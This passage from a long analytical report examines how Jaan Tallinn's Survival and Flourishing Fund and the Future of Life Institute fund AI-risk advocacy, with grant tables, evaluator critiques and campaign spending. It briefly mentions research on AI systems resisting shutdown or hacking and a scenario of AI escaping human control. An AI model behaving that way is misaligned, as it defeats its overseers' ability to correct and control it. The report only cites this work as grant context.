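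If the same rule applied in 2025, Soares and Bourgon could not direct any money to MIRI, and the Main Track's $46,000 came from the other four evaluators, which is consistent with the low figure. The rule can hurt applicants by excluding the evaluators most likely to support them.

Recusal does not remove every kind of influence. MIRI's leaders still helped decide grants to other groups that work on AI risk, and SFF does not restrict how much Recommenders talk to one another or to Tallinn outside the process. SFF's announcement does not list recusals, and it gives totals by track rather than by person, so it does not show which Freedom Track members backed MIRI.

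### What participants say about the process

Zvi's main complaint is the lack of time. In 2024 he had well over 100 applications to evaluate, and about $1 million depended on his decisions alone. He read most applications once and quickly decided they were unlikely to meet his bar. Even for the groups he investigated most, he usually spent 30 to 60 minutes on the phone and seldom longer on other research.

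By 2026 there were more than 200 applications. SFF asks Recommenders to work 30 hours, which leaves less than nine minutes per application even if they spend no time in meetings. Zvi has always spent more than 30 hours, sometimes several times more. He views SFF positively overall but thinks nobody can keep track of that many applications at once.

Evaluators rely more on reputation when time is short. Zvi was most confident about a project if someone he trusted worked on it or vouched for it, or if it had an impressive achievement he could check. He admits that this favours insiders. He tried to correct for it but doubts that he did enough, and he apologised to applicants whose projects might have convinced him if he'd had more time.

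Applicants also learn what evaluators like. After the 2021 round, Zvi Mowshowitz publicly pointed out that the process rewarded groups for asking for a lot of money and for telling a clear story with links to credible people. In 2024 he found many applications that took this approach.

Large requests used to help applicants because of how Recommenders entered their curves. They could set only the value of the first dollar, the amount at which more money became useless, and how much the line between the two bent. Suppose the line is straight and ends at the amount requested. If a group asks for $100,000, the value of another dollar has halved by the time it has $50,000, but if it asks for $500,000, the value has fallen by only a tenth at that point. By 2024 Recommenders could build a curve from several straight pieces, so they could value a group's first $100,000 highly and the rest at zero.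 Zvi thinks asking for more still helps a little, though it backfired with at least one Recommender.

Zach, a Main Track Recommender in 2026, is harsher in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026). He says the software was unreliable and the applications were so long that he thinks he did not read any in full. At one stage, SFF asked Recommenders to spend an hour scoring their interest in 150 to 200 applications, or about 20 seconds on each.

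Zach's most serious criticism is that some Recommenders entered curves that did not match their views. One experienced colleague had valued all funding beyond $1.7 million at zero for every applicant, and changed this after Zach objected. Another Recommender, who thought he might be that colleague, replied that the figure made more sense in context but endorsed the rest of the criticism. Zach expects more errors in the Matching Pledges, because SFF explained the details only at the end and some people probably kept the default settings. Such mistakes directly affect how much groups receive. He still thinks SFF's grants probably achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget.

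Ethan, who runs Survival and Flourishing Corp, replied in the comments. He wrote that Recommenders had to skim about 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50, and that they could divide up the detailed work. Zach had complained that applicants wait five months for a decision. Ethan answered that Speculation Grants exist to get money out faster, and that Speculators had approved over $8 million in April and May 2026. He thought a shorter form would attract more careless applications. He conceded that the software has bugs and promised to interview Recommenders about improvements.

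One of Zach's complaints is that SFF had recently tried out confusing eligibility policies, some of them meant to stop "advocacy" projects from taking a large share of the money. He thinks these policies wasted evaluators' time and left applicants uncertain. Ethan does not mention them in his reply. Whatever policy SFF settled on, it did not exclude campaign groups altogether, since SFF recommended money for PauseAI in its 2026 round.

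According to its general guidance, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives feedback only to applicants it recommends for funding, so rejected groups do not learn whether an evaluator disliked their plans or barely read them.

Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone Infrastructure, has tried to fix some of these problems on a separate platform that also uses the S-Process. In his announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, he puts the first round at about $20 million and offers evaluators 2% of the money they recommend. Applicants have to answer only four questions, and evaluators can skip applications outside the areas they know.

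### How far the results reflect Tallinn's own views

Tallinn's influence on the Recommenders may go beyond choosing and weighting them. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* argues that they have a strong incentive to recommend what the funder wants because they are openly competing for his money, while foundation staff have more secure positions and can concentrate on finding good grants. Habryka disagreed, arguing that foundation staff share a reputation and so tend to present a united front to the funder, whereas S-Process evaluators with different worldviews criticise one another's proposals.

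The same essay describes SFF as lacking institutional memory, since it assembles a new panel each year. A commenter called this an overstatement because three to six Recommenders usually return, and the 30 to 40 Speculators and the paid staff stay on. This continuity preserves knowledge about applicants, but it also leaves much of the influence with people Tallinn already trusts.

Recommenders have considerable freedom within these limits. When Zvi joined the Freedom Track in 2024, he asked how much weight to give to freedom and was told "some, but not to the exclusion of other factors". He funded many projects with no direct link to freedom. He also gave low priority to programmes that recruit and train people for the field, partly because he expected other Recommenders to favour them.

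An S-Process grant is therefore good evidence that at least one person Tallinn trusts thought highly of the recipient, and that Tallinn did not object strongly enough to remove the grant. It is much weaker evidence that he agrees with the recipient's campaign. Grants he makes on his own, like the $1 million for Tegmark's group, are a better guide to his judgment.

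## What the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant lists show

SFF's 2026 round was nearly twice the size of its 2025 round, but grants to groups that mainly campaign on AI fell from $3.9 million to $2.5 million, or from 11% of the round to 4%.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund does not label grants as advocacy, so these figures depend on sorting the recipients by hand. The strict count covers groups that mainly campaign, and the wide count adds those that mainly inform. Each group counts in full or not at all. The amounts for 2026 come from the fund's full grant table, and those for 2024 and 2025 from its announcements of each round.

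| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole round | $19.01 million | $34.33 million | $63.14 million |
| Strict count | $2.41 million (13%) | $3.92 million (11%) | $2.55 million (4%) |
| Wide count, without policy institutes | $4.08 million (21%) | $10.70 million (31%) | $7.05 million (11%) |
| Wide count, with policy institutes | $7.64 million (40%) | $16.87 million (49%) | $15.96 million (25%) |

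The last row is the roughest estimate. It leaves out university departments but includes about a dozen institutes each year that study AI policy or advise governments, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. Many of these institutes would object to being called advocates, so the 31% for 2025 is a better estimate of how much went to shaping what the public and the companies think.

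From 2024 to 2025 the strict share hardly changed, while the wide share without policy institutes rose from 21% to 31%. Most of the growth in advocacy funding therefore went to groups that explain AI risks or warn about them rather than lobby.

About half of the 2025 round falls outside even the widest count. That half includes technical research at FAR AI ($919,000), the forecasting site Metaculus ($750,000) and the DNA-screening project SecureDNA ($1.5 million). An EA Forum post, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), estimates that about $29 million went to AI work of every kind and about $2.5 million to biosecurity. By that estimate, the strict count is about 14% of SFF's AI funding.

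### The fall in 2026

Five of the six groups in the strict count for 2025 are missing from the 2026 list: the AI Policy Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, the Center for Humane Technology and the Secure AI Project. So is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is in the wide count. Only Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) returned, and its recommendation rose from $150,000 to $1,012,000. PauseAI was new.

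The share was lower partly because Moskovitz joined as a second funder, and his $29 million made the round much larger. But Tallinn's own support for campaign groups also fell. He put about $34 million into each round, of which about $3.9 million was for groups in the strict count in 2025 and about $1.5 million in 2026, assuming that the two amounts in each row of the table follow the order of the two funders' names.

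Meanwhile, Tallinn gave far more to some other organisations. His funding for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, rose from $548,000 to $2.2 million. His share of the grants to Oath Technologies and Atlas Computing, neither of which was in the 2025 round, came to $4.8 million.

One 2026 Recommender complained about eligibility policies, some of which were meant to limit how much advocacy projects received. These policies could explain the missing groups. The pattern partly fits this explanation, since the groups that mostly promote particular bills are gone, while a protest movement and a litigation group remain. But some groups may not have applied, or may have found other donors. SFF also warns that its table may not yet include the latest recommendations, so a few of the missing groups could still appear.

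### Groups in the strict count

The table gives SFF's recommendations in thousands of dollars, including Matching Pledges. A dash means that the group was not on that year's list.

| Group | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | 142 | 1,635 | – |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 1,621 | 772 | – |
| Encode | 50 | 516 | – |
| Center for Humane Technology | – | 468 | – |
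| Secure AI Project | – | 383 | – |
| LASST | 278 | 150 | 1,012 |
| Center for AI Policy | 288 | – | – |
| The Midas Project | 31 | – | – |
| PauseAI Global | – | – | 1,497 |
| PauseAI Deutschland | – | – | 38 |
| **Total** | **2,410** | **3,924** | **2,547** |

The Action Fund, Encode and the Secure AI Project are the easiest to classify because all three promote AI safety bills. Together they account for $1.67 million, or 5%, of the 2025 round.

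A reader who considers the AI Policy Institute's polling to be research could move its funding to the wide count, which would cut the strict total for 2025 by more than 40%.

The Center for Humane Technology is harder to classify. It became known for criticizing social media and still works on that issue, so some of its $468,000 may have paid for campaigns that have little to do with the dangers of powerful AI.

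LASST uses lawsuits and other legal tools, and it works on biotechnology as well as AI. Legal Safety Lab, a Dutch foundation, is a related case. In 2024 LASST received a $29,000 grant on the lab's behalf. By 2026 the recommendation for the lab had reached $771,000, and counting the lab as a campaign group would raise that year's strict share from 4% to 5%.

Two smaller groups appear only in 2024: the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress, and The Midas Project, which publicly criticises AI companies that break their safety promises. Global Shield, which urges governments to prepare for catastrophes of all kinds, received $424,000 that year. It counts as a policy institute here because most of its work is not specific to AI, but it does lobby. Including it in the strict count would raise the 2024 share from 13% to 15%.

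### Groups that only the wide count includes

| Group | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 505 | 2,035 | 1,305 |
| MIRI | 54 | 1,607 | – |
| Palisade Research | 586 | 1,133 | 1,842 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | 520 | 783 | 807 |
| CivAI | – | 600 | 250 |
| AI Lab Watch | – | 371 | – |
| OAISIS | – | 251 | – |
| Psst.org | – | – | 294 |
| **Total** | **1,665** | **6,780** | **4,498** |

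The AI Futures Project received more than any other organisation in the 2025 round. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems improve themselves and may escape human control within a few years. The project presents the scenario as a forecast, but a widely read forecast of disaster can change more minds than an advertisement, so it would be odd to leave the project out of every count of advocacy.

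Palisade Research runs experiments on dangerous behaviour in AI systems, such as hacking or resisting shutdown, and presents the results to the public and officials. It uses the methods of a technical research group, but chooses many of its experiments for what they will show people outside the field. CivAI does similar work through interactive demonstrations of what AI can already do, including faking voices and writing fraudulent messages.

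The case for calling Tarbell advocacy is the weakest, because Tarbell trains and pays journalists who cover AI, but the journalists and their editors decide what to write. A funder might expect more reporting to increase concern about AI, but some of the reporting could also embarrass the funder.

AI Lab Watch scored AI companies on their safety practices. OAISIS and Psst.org help people inside technology companies raise concerns about their employers. All three can put pressure on companies without asking for a law or organising a campaign.

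MIRI is the strongest candidate for the strict count, since it now argues publicly for a halt to superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety, the Action Fund's sister charity, also speaks out in public, but it does enough technical research to stay out of both counts. These two choices matter most because the Center's recommended funding fell steeply between 2024 and 2025 while MIRI's rose.

| Strict share of the round | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
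|---|---|---|---|
| As counted above | 13% | 11% | 4% |
| With MIRI | 13% | 16% | 4% |
| With the Center for AI Safety | 19% | 12% | 5% |
| With both | 19% | 17% | 5% |

Whether the campaign groups' share rose or fell between 2024 and 2025 therefore depends on how one classifies two organisations. The share fell substantially in 2026 however they are classified.

### Large changes from 2024 to 2025

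The strict share changed little, but the recommendations for some groups changed much more. The AI Policy Institute's recommendation grew more than elevenfold and Encode's tenfold, while the Action Fund's fell by half.

New evaluators probably explain some of this. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Main Track Recommenders directed $1,508,000 to the Action Fund and nothing to the AI Policy Institute in 2024. In 2025, they directed $445,000 to the Action Fund and $958,000 to the institute. None of the three Main Track Recommenders who agreed to be named in 2024 was among the four named in 2025. The anonymous members may have stayed, but much of the panel had changed.

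This explanation works less well for Encode. Almost all of Encode's money in 2025, $504,000, came from the Freedom Track, which had given it $21,000 the year before. At least two of the track's three members were the same in both years. Tallinn had more than quadrupled the track's budget, but the track's support for Encode grew 24-fold. At least one evaluator must have come to think much better of Encode, or to see more use for a larger grant.

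The strict total also depends heavily on one recipient each year. The Action Fund accounts for 67% of it in 2024, the AI Policy Institute for 42% in 2025 and PauseAI Global for 59% in 2026. Had the evaluators rejected the AI Policy Institute in 2025 and spent the money on research, the strict share would have been 7%. The yearly percentages are partly the result of a few people's opinions of a few organisations, so it would be a mistake to read them as a policy on campaigning.

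### Grants outside the main rounds

Much of what Tallinn gave through SFF in 2024 was outside that year's grant round. The Initiative Committee, which makes grants without applications, recommended another $16.6 million. SFF's table lists $1 million of this for the Action Fund and $300,000 for the AI Policy Institute.

Including these two grants raises the strict total for 2024 from $2.4 million to $3.7 million, slightly below the $3.9 million of 2025, so the apparent growth in campaign funding nearly disappears. The AI Policy Institute received $442,000 in 2024, not $142,000, so its funding rose less than fourfold in 2025 rather than elevenfold. The Action Fund's funding fell more steeply than it first appeared, from $2.6 million in 2024 to $772,000 in 2025.

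The committee also gave $1.2 million to an AI safety project at HitRecord, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt's media company. The table lists both grants as general support, so it is unclear what the company was meant to produce. If the project was a public campaign, the strict total for 2024 would be $4.9 million, the highest of the three years.

Most of the committee's money was for other purposes. The largest grant was $4 million to Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and others went to the Signal Foundation, which runs a private messaging service, and to the statistics website Our World in Data. SFF's table has no Initiative Committee grants after 2024. The committee may have stopped making grants, or SFF may not have published the later ones. If the committee gave to campaign groups in 2025 or 2026, the totals for those years are too low.

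SFF's lists also leave out some of Tallinn's giving. He reported $51 million in grants for 2024. The main round, the Initiative Committee and his part of a separate round on AI chips come to about $39 million. The remaining $12 million or so is not in these lists. Some of the gap may come from timing, since SFF held the main round late in the year and probably paid some of the grants in 2025.

One of his gifts outside SFF went to the AI Safety Fund, which has more than $10 million for technical safety research, not campaigning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names Tallinn as a backer alongside several foundations and the forum's founding members, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The lists cannot rule out a large hidden campaign budget within the missing $12 million, but it would be wrong to assume there is one.

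### Rounds before 2024

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) was late to support AI campaigning. In the second half of 2023 it recommended $420,000 for the newly formed Action Fund, about 4% of the money in its grant table for that round. SFF's announced total was higher than the table's because, at Tallinn's request, it included $9.62 million organised by Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme whose recipients the table does not list.

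No group in the earlier rounds, back to the start of 2021, clearly meets the strict definition. The closest are the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that tries to inform public debate ($44,000 in 2022), and a group of British members of parliament concerned with future generations ($171,000 in 2021).

SFF did recommend grants for advocacy on other subjects. In 2022 it recommended $437,000 for the Center for Election Science, which campaigns for a different voting method in US elections, and $500,000 for 1Day Sooner, which advocates for volunteers in medical trials. It recommended another $96,000 for the Center for Election Science in 2023. Few organisations campaigned on AI risk in those years, so SFF had little to choose from.

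### PauseAI and ControlAI

PauseAI and ControlAI, two of the most visible campaign groups, were missing for most of this period. ControlAI lobbies politicians and runs public campaigns against superintelligence. Neither group appears in any round from 2021 to 2025 or in the Initiative Committee's grants.

This changed for PauseAI in 2026. Its global organisation received the tenth-largest recommendation of the round, with about $1,017,000 from Tallinn and $480,000 from Moskovitz. None of it depends on matching donations. The German branch received another $38,000, all from Tallinn. PauseAI US, a separate organisation, is not in the table, and ControlAI is still missing.

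SFF does not publish the names of unsuccessful applicants, so a group missing from its lists may not have applied, may have failed to get a Speculation Grant, or may have lost out to groups the evaluators preferred. PauseAI's earlier absence is therefore only weak evidence that Tallinn disliked protest groups, while his million dollars in 2026 is fairly strong evidence that he does not dislike them now.

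Some of his money may also have reached grassroots groups through other grantmakers. In 2024 SFF recommended $522,000 for Longview Philanthropy, $530,000 for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and $90,000 for the funding platform Manifund. The Initiative Committee gave Longview a further $700,000. SFF's table lists only the first recipient of each grant, so it does not show whether these organisations passed the money on, or to whom.

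### From a recommendation to a campaign

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant lists record recommendations, which can differ from what groups are paid. The fund warns that Tallinn may drop a grant that is too difficult or slow to arrange. Some groups get more than the recommended amount. The Secure AI Project, for example, was due $137,000 more than its entry in the 2025 count because it had already been awarded a Speculation Grant of $520,000.

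Matching Pledges add a larger uncertainty, almost entirely in the wide count. In the strict count for 2025, only $50,000 of LASST's money depended on other donors. In the wide count without policy institutes, about $3.5 million of the $10.7 million did. The full table lists as matching money all of MIRI's $1,607,000, $1,123,000 for Palisade, $500,000 for the AI Futures Project and $200,000 for Tarbell. These amounts are higher than in the original announcement because some Speculation Grants also required matching.

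If none of these groups had raised any outside money, the wide count would have been $7.2 million, or 21% of the round, the same share as in 2024. That is very unlikely, but it shows how much of the apparent growth depended on other donors. The last deadline passed in June 2026, but SFF's table still lists the amounts pledged and not the amounts claimed.

Like the AI Policy Institute, other groups have fiscal sponsors that make their money hard to find in tax filings. AI Lab Watch's grant went to Lightcone Infrastructure, OAISIS's to a German whistleblowers' association and Encode's 2024 grant to the March On Foundation. A search could also credit a sponsor with money meant for someone else. In 2026 MIRI was the receiving charity for $851,000 to fund the research group AI Impacts and a separate research programme. A reader who looked only at the receiving charities could wrongly conclude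 that SFF was still paying for MIRI's campaign.

Recipients' names also change between lists. The 2025 announcement includes $100,000 for the Open Memetics Institute, but the full table shows the same amount going through the same charity to a group called Epistemic Garden.

Even when the money arrives, no one can trace general support to a particular lobbying effort, advertisement or protest. A group can spend SFF's grant on rent and researchers, which frees other donors' money for a campaign. SFF rarely states a narrower purpose. One exception is the $300,000 that the Initiative Committee gave the Center for AI Safety in 2024 for research relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that controls exports of advanced chips. That grant was for policy work, but the strict count excludes it because the count classifies whole organisations rather than individual grants.

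Only one grant in the 2026 round has the word "advocacy" in its stated purpose. It is $250,000 to Pronomos Capital Management, an investment firm, for advocacy of self-governing jurisdictions.

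## What the Future of Life Institute's programme records show

SFF only gives money away, while FLI also employs policy staff, buys advertising and organises open letters, so grants are only part of FLI's spending on advocacy. In 2025 FLI's own programmes cost $17.6 million, about twice as much as in 2024.

### From research grants to campaigns

FLI started mainly as a funder of research. Elon Musk pledged $10 million for AI safety research in 2015, and that July FLI announced plans to give about $7 million to 37 research teams. Kumar (2015) names the Open Philanthropy Project, now Coefficient Giving, as a second source of that money, alongside Musk. The EA Forum entry gives the total for the round as $6.5 million. In 2018 FLI gave another $2 million to 10 researchers. The Future of Life Institute (2018) described both rounds as part of Musk's pledge.

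According to ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer, FLI spent $10.6 million in total from 2015 to 2019 and paid no salaries. If it paid out both research rounds in full during those years, the rounds made up at least 80% of its spending.

Buterin's gift allowed FLI to fund more research and hire staff. In July 2021 FLI announced a $25 million multi-year grant programme for work on existential risk. It also paid its first salaries that year, and the best-paid person on its tax return was its director of US and international policy. By 2022 it had a paid director of communications as well, so it was building a policy and communications team before it published its best-known open letter.

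That letter, in March 2023, asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 33,000 people signed it, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. The letter probably cost little compared with FLI's grants, since all of FLI's own work that year, including policy and communications, cost $6.1 million.

FLI has continued to fund research since then. It divided $240,000 among 16 projects on using AI to solve specific problems, some of them in health, energy and poverty (Future of Life Institute, 2024). It also still funds PhD students who work on preventing an AI catastrophe. Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026* describes five years of funding, with a stipend of up to $40,000 a year at American, British and Canadian universities and $10,000 for research costs.

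### Spending by category

The table gives FLI's spending in millions of dollars. The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from its *2024 FLI Audited Financials*, apart from management costs and totals, which come from its tax returns. The 2025 figures come from the following year's accounts.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to other charities | 9.2 | 7.3 | 26.7 |
| FLI's own programmes | 6.1 | 8.6 | 17.6 |
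| Management and general costs | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Total | 16.3 | 17.4 | 46.2 |

FLI has some freedom in how it divides spending between the first two rows. It originally reported $9.9 million in grants for 2023, but a year later it reclassified about $660,000 of that as spending on its own programmes.

Marketing and communications was the largest item in FLI's own programmes in 2025, at $5.8 million. Staff cost $4.5 million, legal and professional services $3.9 million, contracts and awards $2.0 million, and travel and events $1.3 million. Some of this money paid for work other than advocacy, such as running the research grants, so FLI's direct spending on advocacy was probably between the $5.8 million for marketing and the $17.6 million total, or 13% to 38% of its budget.

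The marketing figure leaves out the staff time spent on communications work. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2024 Annual Report* (2026) mentions opinion articles, comments to the press, speaking engagements and guest appearances on podcasts.

The accounts have no separate line for policy work or lobbying. The $3.9 million for legal and professional services could include fees for outside lobbyists, among many other things. Longterm Wiki puts FLI's lobbying spending at $360,000 but gives no year or source. If the figure is right and applies to 2024, lobbying was about 2% of that year's spending and well below the $1 million cap in the expenditure test. The lobbying schedule of FLI's full tax return would be a much better source.

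FLI's accounts do not divide its policy spending between the United States and Europe. FLI is listed in the German parliament's register of lobbyists and in the EU Transparency Register, where organisations that try to influence EU policy disclose their activities and funding. It also sent the Trump administration proposals for the administration's AI Action Plan. According to FLI's *Our Work*, these included protecting the presidency from a loss of control over AI and American workers from losing their jobs.

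Some of FLI's policy work goes beyond asking for laws. In March 2026, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to work with FLI on a training course for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. FLI lists this on its *Communications* page.

### Grants to campaign groups

FLI has published records of grants to two groups that are clearly advocacy groups in the strict sense. The Future of Life Institute's *Encode* (2025) records $250,000 in general support for Encode, which SFF has also funded. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) records $200,000 for raising public awareness and organising communities around the message that nobody should build powerful AI until they know how to keep it safe. Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which is separate from SFF's grantee, PauseAI Global.

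The PauseAI US grant almost certainly came from a Future of Life Institute (FLI) programme for building a public movement on AI, because the grant's description matches one of the programme's 14 projects word for word. At launch, FLI offered up to $5 million in total and expected most grants to be between $100,000 and $500,000. FLI's *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI* invited ideas for union organising, social media campaigns and large protests, among other things.

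Unlike SFF, FLI told applicants to this programme that it would probably turn down requests for general support, and it asked for timelines and measurable goals. It strongly preferred projects with professional organisers. Outside experts reviewed the proposals in confidence. Grants could last up to three years, but FLI would at first fund only one year and make later payments depend on progress. This lets FLI check what its money achieves, though how strictly it does so is unclear.

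FLI's page describes all 14 projects. Granted AI's *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*, a copy of the page in a grants database, also names six of the recipients. PauseAI US is a seventh recipient.

| Recipient | Project |
|---|---|
| Blueprint for Free Speech | Mobilising German and Greek trade unions against the misuse of AI |
| Economic Security Project | Policy fights and coalition building in Sacramento to challenge large technology companies |
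| Institute for Security and Technology | Teaching materials for religious communities, with the group AI and Faith |
| INHR | A dialogue between the US, China and the EU on military AI |
| National Association of Voice Actors | A summit on AI and creative work |
| PauseAI US | Public awareness and community organising |
| Young People's Alliance Education Fund | A youth-led, bipartisan framework for AI |

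The other seven projects include a campaign by parents, a "corporate accountability hub", and work to prevent superintelligence and build support for an international moratorium on scaling up AI. Two more involve organising workers, one together with university students. Another is about Buddhism, and the last is meant to raise awareness of the strategic risks of superhuman AI.

No FLI grant to ControlAI, The Midas Project or PauseAI Global has turned up. Any of the three could have received some of the unidentified grants, since some of the projects match their aims. But this is weak evidence, because the projects also match the aims of other groups, such as MIRI.

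A grant could also be missing from FLI's tax return because FLI did not pay it directly. FLI told applicants that it might pay through one of its donor-advised funds or another "funding partner". In that case, the fund's sponsor would report the payment.

### Larger grants to other organisations

The grants to Encode and PauseAI US are small compared with some of FLI's other grants. Grantable, another grants database, counts 12 grants worth $6.3 million on FLI's 2024 tax return. The largest 2024 grant with a known amount went to the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation founded in 1945. According to the federation's *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024), the money was for an 18-month project on how AI affects nuclear weapons, biosecurity, autonomous weapons and cybersecurity.

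The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Grants* also lists grants to Encode, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a group of former world leaders called The Elders, and the economist Anton Korinek's research at the University of Virginia. These bring the total to only six recipients, but FLI publishes grants from its calls for proposals elsewhere.

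FLI's accounts show $7.3 million in grants for 2024, about $1 million more than Grantable's total. Payments to individuals or foreign organisations could explain the difference, because charities report these separately on their tax returns.

In 2025 the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI received $1.95 million in general support, more than four times the combined total for Encode and PauseAI US. The Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026) describes the association's mission as shaping policy, promoting research and building a community, so the grant belongs at most in the wide count. The Future of Life Institute's *Foresight Institute* (2026) records another $485,000 for a programme that develops hopeful visions of the future.

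The Institute for Family Studies, a research group that works on marriage and child-rearing, received $550,000 for a project called "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Institute for Family Studies* (2026). The project aims to change how companies develop AI, but the group mostly produces research, so it is less clearly an advocacy group.

Other grants on FLI's 2025 list went to CARMA, which studies the risks of advanced AI and promotes its findings, and to the Talos Fellowship, which helps people start careers in European AI policy. Under *Mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, FLI also offered up to $4 million for work against the concentration of power through AI, including research on the most likely ways this could happen.

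Most of FLI's 2025 grant money is still unaccounted for. The 2025 grants with known amounts, including one for journalism, total about $3.5 million. Even if the movement-building programme spent its full $5 million that year, about $18 million of the $26.7 million in grants went elsewhere. Some of it must have gone to the smaller institutional grants and the PhD fellowships, but FLI's website only "highlights some" of its institutional grants. The share of grants that went to advocacy therefore can't be calculated for FLI, although it can for SFF.

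### Journalists, storytellers and online creators

FLI also pays people to report on AI or make videos and films about it. The Future of Life Institute's *Bureau of Investigative Journalism* (2026) records $487,000 for "Unmasking AI", an investigation of the risks of AI and of relations between technology companies and governments. FLI states that it has no editorial control over the reporting, but its description of the grant includes the political aim of raising public awareness and influencing policy and regulation. FLI chose to fund reporting that it expected to help its cause, which is compatible with leaving the journalists free to decide what they write.

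FLI does not mention editorial control in its descriptions of its other media grants. One is a 2024 grant to Tarbell for journalists who report on present and future harms from AI. Another is $250,000 for the AI Narrative Project, which encourages storytellers to cover AI safety in the mass media, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Narrative Project* (2026). FLI may have made the same promise to these groups in their grant agreements, so the omission does not show that it reviews their work.

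In 2025, FLI funded the media company HitRecord, which SFF had funded in 2024, to make digital content about the risks and ethics of AI. The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* adds that the company develops mainstream films and television projects with advice from experts. This makes it more likely that SFF's money was also for work aimed at the public, although the two funders may have paid for different things.

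FLI supports smaller producers through the Digital Media Accelerator. A listing for the programme on an effective altruism website suggests explanatory YouTube videos, TikTok accounts with daily AI news, podcasts, and newsletters about safety research. Creators can apply at any time. FLI looks for people who already have an audience and want to cover AI safety regularly rather than in a single video.

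The Future of Life Institute (FLI) tells applicants to its *Digital Media Accelerator* that AI companies are "recklessly racing" to build systems they cannot control. According to Granted AI, the topics FLI suggests include extinction, lost jobs and the power of large technology companies. A creator who thinks these dangers are exaggerated would probably not apply, so FLI can influence what the programme produces without editing anything. The available evidence shows what FLI wants to fund, but not which creators it paid, how much they received, or whether FLI could ask for changes.

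FLI also runs contests. In one, it offered five prizes of $10,000 each for educational works about superintelligence. In another, it offered more than $100,000 in prizes for digital media based on *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by Aguirre, so entrants had to engage with FLI's own argument.

### Work with religious groups

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has a programme called "Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures". FLI's stated reason for it is that most people in the world belong to a traditional religion, but religious views are largely absent from discussions of AI strategy. The programme helps religious groups express their hopes and concerns about AI and resist its harms. FLI has also invited proposals for religious projects that respond to the race to build artificial general intelligence.

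FLI's grants include three religious projects. Organized Intelligence, a faith-informed initiative based in Utah, brings people together to discuss the ethical and spiritual questions that AI raises. The Institute for Security and Technology is writing teaching materials with the group AI and Faith, and the Engaged Buddhists for Responsible AI Initiative is studying which Buddhist groups might work on AI safety. The grant amounts were not found, but the two grants in the movement-building programme were probably between $100,000 and $500,000 each.

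FLI also publishes religious material itself. In 2026 this included an explanation of the Pope's first encyclical, which is about AI, and an article by an evangelical thinker on how AI could support a Protestant understanding of work.

### The campaigns FLI runs itself

The Statement on Superintelligence, which FLI released in October 2025, is a single sentence calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. The announcement on FLI's website is now dated March 2026, which is misleading because Combs had already described the Statement as an event of late 2025 in *'Protect what's human'* in February 2026.

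The initial signatories came from across politics and public life. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative media figures Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. The number of signatories soon passed 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

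The Statement asks for much more than the 2023 letter, which proposed a pause of at least six months. The prohibition it proposes has no end date, and the Statement does not explain how to measure the scientific agreement and public support needed to lift it. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, who signed the Statement, argued that it was not a ban in the usual sense but a requirement for adequate safety measures. But the text uses the word "prohibition", and until both conditions are met, the effect on a company would be the same as that of a ban.

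FLI published an opinion poll with the Statement, in which 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 73% wanted strong regulation of AI. Only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, then FLI's president, concluded that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That goes too far, because people who did not choose the status quo may have been unsure or wanted only modest rules. The 64% figure is better evidence of support for what the Statement proposes.

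Protect What's Human, which FLI launched in February 2026, is mainly an advertising campaign. FLI planned to start by spending a six- or seven-figure sum in each of the first five states. The campaign "could" spend up to $8 million, which is more than FLI spent on all its marketing and communications in 2025. Accounts showing its actual spending in 2026 are not yet available.

The advertisements have little in common with the Statement. Combs describes two one-minute spots. In one, the narrator wonders whether children will grow up with human friends, teachers and first dates, and whether they will still think for themselves. In the other, the narrator praises the hands that built America, and the spot closes with a written appeal to viewers to regulate AI. As he describes them, neither mentions superintelligence or human extinction, and neither includes an appeal to support a particular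 bill. FLI could therefore probably run them without counting the cost as lobbying.

In FLI's announcement of the campaign, Hardin notes that several states were considering AI laws and complains that the views of ordinary Americans were missing from the debate about the 2026 elections. He says the campaign would show where politicians disagreed with their constituents. FLI is allowed to criticise politicians over AI policy as long as it stays out of the elections themselves.

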